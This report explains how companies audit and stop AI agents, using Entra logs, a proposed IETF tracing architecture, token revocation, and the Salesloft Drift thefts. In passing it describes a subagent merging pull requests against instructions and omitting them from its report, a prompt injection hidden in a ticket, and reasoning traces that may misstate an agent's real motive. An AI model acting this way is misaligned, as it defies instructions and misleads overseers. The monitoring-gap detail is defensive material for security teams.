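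Microsoft Entra adds an "agentType" property to its logs. According to Microsoft, the value "notAgentic" indicates an ordinary user or application, while other values distinguish a blueprint, an agent identity and an agent's user account. Administrators can filter sign-ins to show only agents. But Entra still files events under its older types of account. For example, it records the creation of an agent identity as the creation of a service principal, and an agent's sign-ins can appear in any of four sign-in logs. A script that retrieves these records through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365, has to send a special header to receive the value for an agent's user account.

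Entra ID Protection learns what an agent normally does and flags unusual behavior, which can help a company notice that something is wrong. This requires Microsoft's P2 plan, which costs extra.

### Tracing one suspicious message

Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series for the security company Red Canary, staged three incidents in May 2026 and traced each one through Microsoft's logs. In one of them, a message with the text "Greetings from your robot overlords" and a link appeared in a Teams channel. An investigator would trace it like this:

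1. A recipient reports the message. This creates an entry in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, with the reporter's name, the message's number and the sender's account number. It contains neither the sender's name nor the message.
2. The investigator searches for the message number and finds the entries that Teams created when the message went out. They contain the account name (MrRoboto4), the channel, the time, the link and an internet address that belongs to Microsoft. Nothing in them marks the account as an agent's.
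3. These entries also identify the access token. The investigator looks it up in the log of Graph requests and finds that the request really came from a different address, apparently from a script on a Mac. This log also lists the token's permissions, which covered mail as well as Teams.
4. The same token appears in the log of non-interactive sign-ins. This log identifies MrRoboto4 as an agent's user account, linked to an agent identity called Agent001 and a blueprint called "Dev Agent Identity Blueprint - NOT FOR PROD".

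The investigator had to go through three kinds of log to confirm that the sender was an agent, which the recipient already knew because Teams had labeled it as one in the chat. The token's identifier also has a different field name in each log. In Graeber's example, the Graph log has a field with the same name as the one in the Teams entries, but it is empty, so an investigator who matched the two logs by field name would find nothing.

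This trail identifies the account, the agent and the permission, but not a requester. It could also mislead an investigator about the cause, because Graeber sent the message himself, without an AI model. He used a short script, which he published, and the blueprint's secret to get a token for the agent's account. In these logs, "agent" describes the type of account, not whatever was controlling it. The mention of a scripting tool was a clue, but the sender's software supplies that description and can enter anything there. An investigator who assumed that a model had sent the message might spend days looking for the prompt that caused it, when the problem was a stolen secret.

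### An email with two names on it

In another of Graeber's incidents, an agent used a real person's mailbox to send an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside company's finance chief. This time the first record, a Purview entry, was much more useful. It named both the agent and the person, so the investigator knew at once that the agent had acted on that person's behalf. The investigator still needed the Graph log to find the true IP address.

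The sign-in log supports the same conclusion only indirectly. Entra has no field that records whether an agent signed in for itself or for a person. Graeber had to infer this from a combination of values, in which the application was an agent and the subject was not. He worked out the combinations by trying each kind of sign-in and comparing the results.

Even with both names, the record doesn't show that the person wanted this email. A separate entry shows that he had agreed about twenty minutes earlier to let agents based on this blueprint act for him. That was general permission, not a request to send an invoice. The email's record also indicates that it was sent without saving a copy in his Sent folder, so he might not have noticed it.

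### A change that the log didn't attribute to an agent

The third incident shows that an audit depends on the platform filling in its fields correctly. Agent001 added a secret to a production blueprint, which would let anyone with the secret authenticate as that blueprint's agents. Graeber found that Entra's audit log recorded the change and named Agent001, but marked the agent as "notAgentic" and left its blueprint field blank. An administrator who searched the log for changes by agents would have missed the change. Entra Agent ID was still in preview at the time, so Microsoft may have fixed this since. A company can check by having a harmless agent make a change and then searching the log for it.

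The audit entry had no IP address or token identifier, so Graeber had to match it to a Graph request by the agent's identity, the type of action and the time. The request he chose came 59 seconds before the audit entry. He warns that such matching is always prone to error. His own example may illustrate the risk, because the request's URL contains the identifier of the development blueprint, whereas the audit entry shows the secret on the production blueprint. He may have altered some identifiers before publishing, but an investigator with only these two entries couldn't be sure that they recorded the same event.

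Graeber ends with questions that the logs don't resolve, including whether a planted instruction, a hijacked owner's account or a stolen blueprint secret caused the change. He advises asking the agent's sponsor or owner what the agent was supposed to do.

### What each design can answer

The person named in a log may not be the one who made the request. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, points out that an agent may use its maker's identity when somebody else invokes it, and that some public agents let anonymous visitors use an authenticated identity. Shamir's company sells a tool for finding such arrangements, but the arrangements result from how people connect agents to services. If Omar built an agent that uses his own connection to a file service and Dana asked it to change a file, the service could record Omar as the person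 who made the change.

The table compares what an audit can establish from the platform's own record under each of the three designs, assuming the platform fills in the record's fields correctly.

| Question | Agent uses a person's account | Agent has its own account | Credential names both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which agent? | No | Yes, unless agents share the account | Yes, unless agents share the account |
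| Which session? | No | Only if the platform records a session identifier | Only if the platform records a session identifier |
| At whose request? | No, because the person's name appears whether or not she asked | Only if the platform stores the requester separately | Yes, if a person started the run |
| Under what permission? | The person's, within the token's limits | The agent's, within the token's limits | Whatever the person, the agent and the token all allow |
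| On whose decision? | No | No | No |
| Why? | No | No | No |

Naming both parties mainly helps identify the requester. GitHub gets much the same benefit for Copilot by giving the agent its own account and recording the user in a separate field. None of the designs automatically identifies the session, so the platform has to add a session field whichever design it chooses.

Permissions can also change between an action and its investigation. Dana may have lost access to the repository since the action, or the agent's role may have expanded. The log therefore needs to include the permissions in effect at the time of the action. Microsoft's Graph log does this by listing what each token allowed.

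### A proposal for linked records

Graeber could follow his Teams message because Microsoft ran every system involved. Dana's agent opened a pull request on one company's platform and posted about it on another's, and the two logs share no identifier. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to link such records across companies.

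Everyone involved would keep records of their own part. The software Dana uses would record her prompts and approvals, the agent would record its actions and any work it delegated, and each service would record what it carried out. The proposal defines four types of record:

| Record | What it contains | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | Dana asks for the bug fix |
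| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The coding agent lets a subagent run tests for half an hour |
| Action | What happened at the service, who did it and for whom | The code host opens the pull request |
| Authorization transition | Permissions before and after a change, and what caused it | Dana lets the agent write code as well as read it |

Identifiers that travel with each request link the records. The action record for the pull request might look like this, although Kühlewind and Birkholz stress that their field names are only placeholders:

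```json
{
  "event_id": "action-7",
  "trace_id": "dana-bugfix",
  "parent_id": "prompt-1",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "coding-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": { "target": "code-host", "operation": "open_pull_request" },
  "authorization": { "scope": ["code:write"] }
}
```

Every record from the bug fix has the same "trace_id", including the chat service's record of the message. The "parent_id" identifies the event that led to this one, here Dana's prompt. An auditor could follow these references from the pull request back to her prompt. The auditor could also work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment by putting the authorization transitions in order.

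Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Each company could blame the others. With linked records, the traveler could see whether "cheap" disappeared from the request before or after it reached the agency, which would help them claim a refund.

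The proposal includes two optional safeguards against false records. The first, attestation, provides evidence of where a record came from. In the weakest form, the agent or service signs its own record. In a stronger form, a separate verifier checks evidence of which software was running and its configuration. The second is a transparency log, which lets an operator add entries but not remove them unnoticed. The log issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or secretly change it.

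The safeguards address different kinds of cheating. A transparency log would preserve false records as well as true ones, and attestation alone wouldn't stop an operator from deleting an embarrassing record. A company could use both, either or neither, depending on how much its auditors need to prove.

### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group, in a request titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The request's history shows that the IETF declined it on July 6. Flanagan reported that a session with the same name took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The IETF's agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and a draft charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions.

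The architecture is still an individual draft. The latest version is dated September 7, 2026, and will expire in March 2027 unless renewed. It leaves the exact formats to future specifications, so a platform can't yet adopt it as is.

Older ways of signing in are another obstacle. On a mailing list in May, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on chains that partly rely on browser cookies, API keys or a service's own session tokens instead of OAuth. Agents often use these. If Dana's agent works through her browser, the code host receives her ordinary cookie, which has no place for a trace identifier, so the chain would break at that step. The draft suggests that the identifiers could travel in separate headers, but the browser would have to add them and the code host would have to record them.

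### An agent's record of its own work

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should have to trust the agent, since its behavior is what the auditor is investigating. An agent's own log may be useful for finding faults, but it can't prove to an outsider what the agent did. At Bashi AI, for example, the research subagent that merged two pull requests against its instructions didn't mention the merges in its report. GitHub's records were more reliable because GitHub itself carried out and recorded the merges.

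The service should therefore record the request it received, not the agent's account of it. This works well when the platform and the agent belong to different companies, but GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft all sell agents that run on their own platforms. If Copilot damages a customer's code, the main evidence about GitHub's product is GitHub's own log.

A customer can reduce this dependence by streaming the log to its own storage as events happen, so that the vendor can't later alter old entries unnoticed. The customer still has to trust that the entries were accurate and complete when they arrived. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone who keeps records colludes.

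The person's side of the record can also be false. An agent that controls Dana's browser can click "approve", and the record would show her approval. For important decisions, a platform could ask Dana to confirm with a fingerprint or a security key that the agent can't operate. That would prove that she took part, but not that she had read the change. The records at Bashi AI couldn't prove that the technical lead had taken part.

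### Why did the agent do it?

An investigator with the full session can usually see what information the agent had. If the agent removed the refund limit just after reading a ticket with the hidden text "remove the refund limit", the likely cause is fairly clear. The audit log alone would show only that an agent had made the change at Dana's request, so she might get the blame.

Many cases are less clear. Some models also produce a reasoning trace, the text they generate while working toward an answer or action. Kühlewind and Birkholz would include it in the interaction record where the model's developer makes it available. Suppose the trace reads, "The limit duplicates a check elsewhere, so I can remove it." This is valuable evidence because the investigator can verify the claim. If no other check exists, the agent probably made a mistake about the code.

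But the model also produced the trace, which may leave out what actually led to the action. The model might have removed the limit because that made a failing test pass, then generated a more acceptable reason. A person's explanation has the same weakness, but an investigator can question the person, compare the answers with what others remember and ask about earlier decisions. If the investigator questions the model later, it generates a new explanation in much the same way rather than recalling what happened.

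Rerunning the session is a better test. The investigator could restore the same files and instructions, remove the suspicious ticket and see whether the agent still deletes the limit. Models don't behave identically every time, so this takes many runs. If the agent deletes the limit in 18 of 20 runs with the ticket and in none of 20 without it, the ticket very likely caused the change. The operator needs to have recorded the model version, the standing instructions and everything the agent read, not just prompts and final answers. The developer must also still offer that version.

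An audit can explain one action without showing whether the model is generally safe. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that auditing doesn't solve the problem of aligning the model behind the agent.

### What session logs reveal about employees

The records that explain an agent's behavior are also the most intrusive. If Dana had used Copilot to draft a request for medical leave, GitHub's session data would include her prompt, even if she had typed it in an editor on her own laptop. Once the data reaches the company's logging system, GitHub's limits on who can see it no longer apply, so the company has to set its own.

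An employer can argue that it pays for the tool and already logs work email, and it can't investigate a planted instruction without seeing what the agent read. These are good reasons to keep session content for some time, but not to let managers browse it. If employees expect managers to browse their sessions, some may move sensitive requests to personal AI accounts, which the company can't audit.

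Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest storing the content separately and putting only its hash in the shared record. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and changing the text produces a different hash. An auditor who later gets permission to read Dana's prompt can calculate its hash and compare it with the recorded one to confirm that nobody has edited the prompt. Everyone else sees only the string. A plain hash gives little protection to a short message such as "approve it", because a colleague could hash likely phrases until one matched. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it prevents this.

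Even without any content, a shared trace identifier poses the same privacy risk as any identifier that stays the same across services, and the list of parties shows who worked on the task. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. When a request leaves the company, an opaque code that only the company understands could replace the names of everyone who had handled it. If something went wrong, the supplier who receives Dana's pull request could report the code, and her company could look up who had handled the request.

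Inside the company, the audit log can record the account, agent, session and requester for every action, while the prompts stay in a separate store that fewer people can read. The investigator looking into the refund limit would start with the session identifier on the pull request and ask to see that session's prompts. Dana would have to explain her prompts from that afternoon, but her other prompts from that month would stay private.

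## Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent that is still doing damage is more urgent than auditing it. Suppose an instruction hidden in a ticket hijacks one of the coding agent's sessions at Dana's company, and the session starts pushing harmful changes to repository A. Somebody has to stop the session and decide how much else to shut off at the same time.

| What to stop | Effect on the agent | Innocent work that also stops |
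|---|---|---|
| One session | That run ends | Whatever the run still had to do |
| One token | Requests with that token fail | Anything else that uses the same token |
| One agent | All its sessions at the company lose access | Tasks that colleagues gave the same agent |
| Every agent of one design | All agents built from one template lose access | Other teams' agents |
| A vendor's application | The product loses access for every customer | Work at companies that had no problem |
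| A person's login | Everything acting as that person loses access | The person's own work |

If the company shuts off too little, the agent keeps running, but shutting off too much can cause serious disruption. GitHub warns that its largest emergency actions, which cut off every member's credentials at once, will probably break automations, and that repairing them could take months.

### The smallest cut that works

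Cutting off an agent's access works only if the agent, or whoever controls it, can't restore that access. An attacker who has a GitHub App's private key can replace a revoked token, so the company has to suspend the app, or the app's owner has to replace the key. A hidden instruction usually gives the attacker control of one session but not the key, so ending the session may be enough.

When an agent uses Dana's account, the least disruptive way to stop it depends on how it got access. If she created a token just for the agent, she can delete that token and keep working. If the agent uses her command-line tool's login, she has to revoke the tool's access, which also stops her own commands. If it works in her browser, she has to end her own browser session.

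An administrator who doesn't know which credential the agent used may have to revoke them all. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) gave enterprise owners "break-glass" controls that revoke all of one user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced a narrower version in August. An administrator can now, for example, delete Dana's personal access tokens but leave the SSH keys she uses to push code. Deletion works only for accounts that the company manages. A company that neither manages its members' accounts nor uses single sign-on (one company login for many services) can't revoke or delete credentials in bulk.

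An agent with its own account is easier to stop without locking anyone out, but suspending the account also halts the agent's work for Omar and Mei. If the operator requests a separate token for each session, it can revoke just the hijacked session's token. On GitHub, only the app's owner can revoke a single installation token. A customer can suspend or uninstall the app, so a company that uses a vendor's agent has to either contact the vendor or stop the agent for everyone.

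In principle, a credential that names both the agent and the person it acts for lets the company restrict access most narrowly. The company could withdraw this agent's permission to act for Dana without interrupting her own work or her colleagues' use of the agent. GitLab creates a composite token for each run, so canceling that token would affect only one run. The company could also remove the agent from repository A, which would stop all its work there without affecting its work in C.

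GitHub comes close to this for apps that act on a user's behalf, but a company's administrators can't revoke a user's authorization of an app. Dana can revoke hers, which takes effect in every organization she belongs to. If she is asleep, her company's administrators have to suspend the app.

### How quickly a revoked token stops working

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to let its token expire. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, and the tokens its apps use for individual users last eight hours by default. But some agents also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens and which lasts six months on GitHub. Such an agent will keep renewing its access until somebody revokes the refresh token too.

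Revocation ends access early. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard procedure:

1. The application sends the token to the issuer, with proof of the application's own identity.
2. The issuer checks that it gave the token to this application.
3. The issuer invalidates the token. It may also cancel other tokens based on the same grant of permission. If the token is a refresh token, it should cancel the related access tokens as well, if it is able to revoke those.
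4. The issuer confirms. If it replies that its service is unavailable, the application must assume that the token still exists.

This procedure is meant for applications that revoke their own tokens when they no longer need them, for instance when a user logs out. Only the application that received a token can revoke it this way, and Lodderstedt and colleagues didn't intend the procedure as a defense against theft. A hijacked agent is unlikely to revoke its own token, so administrators need separate controls. The standard allows for these, since users and issuers can withdraw access at any time.

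Other services may still accept a token after its issuer has revoked it. Some tokens are self-contained, so a service can verify the issuer's signature and read the permissions and expiry time from the token itself. This is fast and works even if the issuer is offline. But a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires.

The worst case is easy to calculate:

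further actions = time until the service stops accepting the token ÷ time between actions

If an agent acts every ten seconds and its token still works for an hour after the company revokes its access, it can take up to 360 more actions. If the revocation reaches the service within a minute, the agent can take at most six.

| How the service learns that it should refuse | Delay | Further actions |
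|---|---|---|
| The token expires in eight hours | 8 hours | Up to 2,880 |
| The token expires in an hour | 1 hour | Up to 360 |
| A signal arrives within a minute | 1 minute | Up to 6 |
| The service asks the issuer about each request | Close to zero | 0, or perhaps 1 already in progress |

A one-hour token revoked at a random moment has half an hour left on average, enough for 180 actions at six a minute. Ten parallel sessions would multiply the number of actions by ten. Even six actions can have a large effect, since at Bashi AI one command merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds.

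The last row describes tokens that contain no permissions, only a reference to a record that the issuer keeps. The service has to look up that record for every request, so once the issuer marks it as revoked, the next request fails. The drawbacks are that every request takes an extra step and depends on the issuer being available.

A platform that issues its own tokens and checks them against its own central records avoids most of the delay. A revocation may still take a short time to reach all its servers, and Lodderstedt and colleagues ask implementers to minimize this lag. The hour-long delay is mainly a problem when one company issues the token and another accepts it, as when Dana's company login gives her agent access to an outside service.

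### Signals between services

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework addresses that case by having two services agree in advance to exchange security events. When Dana's company cuts off the agent, its login service sends the outside service a signed message, and the outside service checks the signature and decides what to do. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines common message types, including one that reports a revoked session. South describes the framework as a way to spread revocations in near real time. South also mentions a more forceful design, OpenID Provider Commands, in which the login service can order another service to "Unauthorize" an account.

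The message has to identify the agent. If the agent appears to the outside service only as Dana, the service can only do nothing or cut off Dana. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft, has the same problem. It would let a login service or a security tool ask another service to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new sign-in. That is the right response to a stolen laptop, but using it to end one bad agent session would also stop Dana and every other agent working for her.

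South considers timely revocation across many systems largely unsolved, especially when agents have passed tokens along without contacting the issuer. He therefore suggests limiting how many actions a token allows as well as how long it lasts. If a token allows 50 actions, the agent can take at most 50 more, however late the revocation arrives. But someone has to count the actions, so a service that accepts such tokens loses some of the convenience of checking them independently. The limit also has to fit the task, because a long test run could use up 50 actions in a few minutes.

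### Stop buttons on GitHub, Linear and Entra

The least disruptive control ends a single session. When a user stops a Copilot session, GitHub ends the run and keeps any commits the agent has already pushed. This works because GitHub runs the agent. For an agent on Dana's laptop, the stop button is part of the agent's own software, which may be faulty. *Agent session won't terminate*, a June 2026 bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes a user clicking Stop with no effect while the sidebar showed runs active for up to two hours. One report doesn't show how common this failure is, but it is a good reason for the platform to have a control that doesn't depend on the agent's software.

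GitHub has let customers suspend an app since 2020. Before that, they could block an app only by uninstalling it, and a large organization might then need thousands of people to authorize it again (GitHub, 2020). A suspended app can't access the organization's resources, but members' authorizations stay in place, so the organization can restore the app with one click (GitHub, 2020).

On GitHub, either the customer or the app's owner can suspend an app, and neither can lift the other's suspension. This rule is sensible because a vendor that discovers a leaked key can keep its app off even if a customer wants it back, and a customer who distrusts the agent doesn't have to rely on the vendor's assurances. But the owner has to suspend each installation separately through GitHub's API. A vendor with 5,000 customers would have to send 5,000 requests, so it should write and test a script to do this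 before it needs one.

GitHub's emergency bulk actions delete or block people's tokens and SSH keys, but they don't affect GitHub App installation tokens. An administrator who used them on every user in the company would stop the employees' scripts but leave the agent running under its own identity. Deletion runs in batches, and GitHub warns that it may also delete replacement credentials that people create before it finishes.

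According to Linear's *AI Agents*, an administrator can suspend an agent through the list of members or uninstall it through the list of applications. Each issue delegated to the agent still has a human assignee, so suspending the agent doesn't leave the work without an owner. But suspension stops the agent only in Linear. Linear can refuse the agent's requests but can't shut down the process on the vendor's servers, so if the agent also has access to GitHub, it can continue to push code there.

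Microsoft Entra can stop an agent across more services, because one directory controls access to many of them. An administrator can disable one agent's identity, or stop every agent built from the same template by disabling that template, called a blueprint. If the North America sales agent is misbehaving because of its own instructions, disabling its identity leaves the startup team's agent running. If a thief has the blueprint's credential, the administrator has to disable the blueprint or replace the credential. Microsoft also offers policy templates that block new tokens for agents, but this doesn't by itself cancel a token that an agent already has.

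When an administrator deletes an agent identity or a blueprint in Entra, any user accounts that belonged to the agents remain in the directory, according to Microsoft. These accounts can't sign in, but the directory doesn't show them as disabled or deleted. An administrator has to remove them by hand, using Microsoft Graph or PowerShell. Until then, colleagues could mistake them for working agents, and an investigator could waste time on them.

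Some agents need to be stopped because everyone has forgotten them. According to EntraDiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, Entra has a preview policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The long gap before deletion gives a team time to notice that a yearly job has failed. The policy wouldn't affect a forgotten agent that still runs every night.

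### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to cut off Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, claimed more than 5,000 customers, many of which keep sales and support records in Salesforce. Drift passed information from its chats to Salesforce, using an OAuth token it held for each customer's Salesforce account.

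The thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's advisory on the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), says the thefts from customers began on August 8 and continued until at least August 18. The thieves exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems.

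On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This cut off the application for every customer without waiting for hundreds of administrators to act. But it came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last one Google had dated, so the thieves may already have finished.

The public notice that day urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The revocation covered only Salesforce tokens, but Drift also held tokens for many other services, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had used some of these tokens on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat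 every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesforce blocked Drift from its platform, and from Slack, the same day. Customers who had followed the first notice may therefore have had other tokens exposed during the eight days between the two warnings.

Cloudflare (2025), a large internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own case:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 12 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential |
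| August 17 | The thief copies the text of its support cases in just over three minutes |
| August 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| August 25 | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account, revokes its client secrets and removes Salesloft's software |
| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies the customers affected |

Nobody at Cloudflare knew on August 17 that there was anything to revoke, so a faster revocation mechanism would have made no difference. The thief spent five days looking around first, and noticing that a chatbot's account was counting records at odd hours would have helped far more than cutting the revocation delay from an hour to a minute.

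Most of Cloudflare's work came after the tokens were no longer valid. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests, so Cloudflare searched the stolen text. It found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had used them. The theft was from one chatbot, but Cloudflare also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials.

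The thieves in this case took tokens from the company that sold the chatbot, and no AI model misbehaved. They could have done the same to a vendor of calendar software. But agents make a vendor's store of tokens more attractive to thieves, because an agent is useful only when it can reach many systems.

### What revocation leaves behind

Revoking access prevents further requests but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If the hijacked session has merged code into A, the company has to revert the change and may have to withdraw a release. GitHub deliberately keeps the commits when somebody stops a Copilot session. Users usually want this, but after a hijacking someone has to review them.

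The session may also have created new means of access. Salesloft's intruder added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs on GitHub. A workflow gets a new token from GitHub each time it runs, so a scheduled workflow that the agent added to A could keep running after the company suspends the agent. Administrators cannot manually revoke a workflow's token, and GitHub advises them to turn off the automation service for the repository during an incident.

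Credentials can also be used to create other credentials. GitHub notes that if an organization owner revokes a fine-grained personal access token, any SSH keys created with it continue to work. The token can still read the organization's public resources, and the token's owner can try to reconnect it to the organization. Secrets the agent has copied are worse, because once an attacker has read a password, the company has to change it everywhere it is used.

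Subagents may have their own tokens. If an issuer cancels all the tokens based on the parent agent's grant, a subagent's token from a different grant will still work. A subagent with a separate account, or one that has moved into another company's systems, can therefore continue after its parent has stopped. The issuer needs a record of which token led to which so that it can cancel a parent's token and every token derived from it.

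South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and all its access. A revoked agent may still have a valid registration and be on access lists, so it could regain all its old permissions if somebody later gave it a new token. After a hijacking, the company might suspend the agent, use the session identifier to find and remove everything the session created, and then restore access. If the company no longer needs the agent, it should also delete the agent's identity.

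A banned operator can also come back. South points out that some services that use the Model Context Protocol let any application register itself and receive credentials, with no link to a real developer or organization. If such a service blocks one registration, the operator can quickly create another. On a public code host, an operator like MJ Rathbun's can likewise open a new account with a new email address. Requiring identity documents would make this harder, but it would also end pseudonymous contribution for everyone else. A host could instead limit how many pull requests a new account can open in unfamiliar projects, which would slow down a returning agent without requiring anyone to prove their identity.

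### Who should be able to stop an agent?

Several parties have a good claim to the power to stop the agent. Dana started the task and may be the first to see it going wrong. The sponsor has to answer for the agent, and the administrator of repository A is responsible for the code. The platform and the vendor may learn about an attack before any customer does.

Each of them should be able to stop the agent within the area they are responsible for. Dana should be able to end her own session, the administrator of repository A should be able to block the agent from it, and the sponsor should be able to suspend the agent throughout the company. Colleagues who can only watch are a harder case. According to GitHub, others can read a shared Copilot session but can't steer or modify it, which presumably means they can't stop it either. If Mei sees Dana's session deleting tests at 3 a.m., she needs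 at least a way to pause it until someone with more authority can look.

If many people can stop an agent, some may misuse that power because they dislike the agent or want to sabotage a rival team. GitHub has accepted a similar risk for leaked tokens. Since March 2026, it has let anyone who finds an exposed token of several common types, including those that belong to app users, revoke it without logging in (GitHub, 2026). This is less reckless than it sounds because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, someone with a working token could do much more damage by using it than by revoking it. The argument applies only partly to Mei, who has no token and couldn't use the agent to do harm. A short pause that records her name and notifies Dana would suit her case better than permanent revocation.

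Software can react faster than any of these people. According to *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically revokes tokens that somebody pushes to a public repository. Entra has a policy template that blocks sign-ins by agents that Entra rates as high-risk. Revoking a leaked token is an easy decision because a public token is compromised by definition. Strange behavior is a much less certain sign of a problem, since agents often do unusual things for good reasons.

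Even a low false alarm rate can lead to many mistaken suspensions. Suppose a company has 500 agents and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them each day. That is five mistaken suspensions a day, or about 150 a month. If attackers hijack one agent a month, about 150 of every 151 suspensions will be mistaken. If each mistake stops an agent for half an hour, the company loses 75 hours of agent work a month. But one hijacked agent that runs unnoticed for 12 hours overnight could take 4,320 actions.

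Losing 75 hours is reasonable for agents that handle payments or production code. It probably isn't for agents that tidy up documentation, where an alert to a person would be enough. The loss also depends on how easily the company can undo a mistaken stop. GitHub can't restore a revoked token, so an automatic system should suspend the agent and leave revocation and deletion to a person. It could also start by removing only the agent's write access, unless the suspected harm is data theft.

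Stopping an agent abruptly can create a new danger. At Bashi AI, a script switched off required approvals for ten seconds. If an automatic system had suspended the lead account during that time, it would have blocked the command that restored the rule, and anyone with write access could have merged unreviewed code until somebody noticed.
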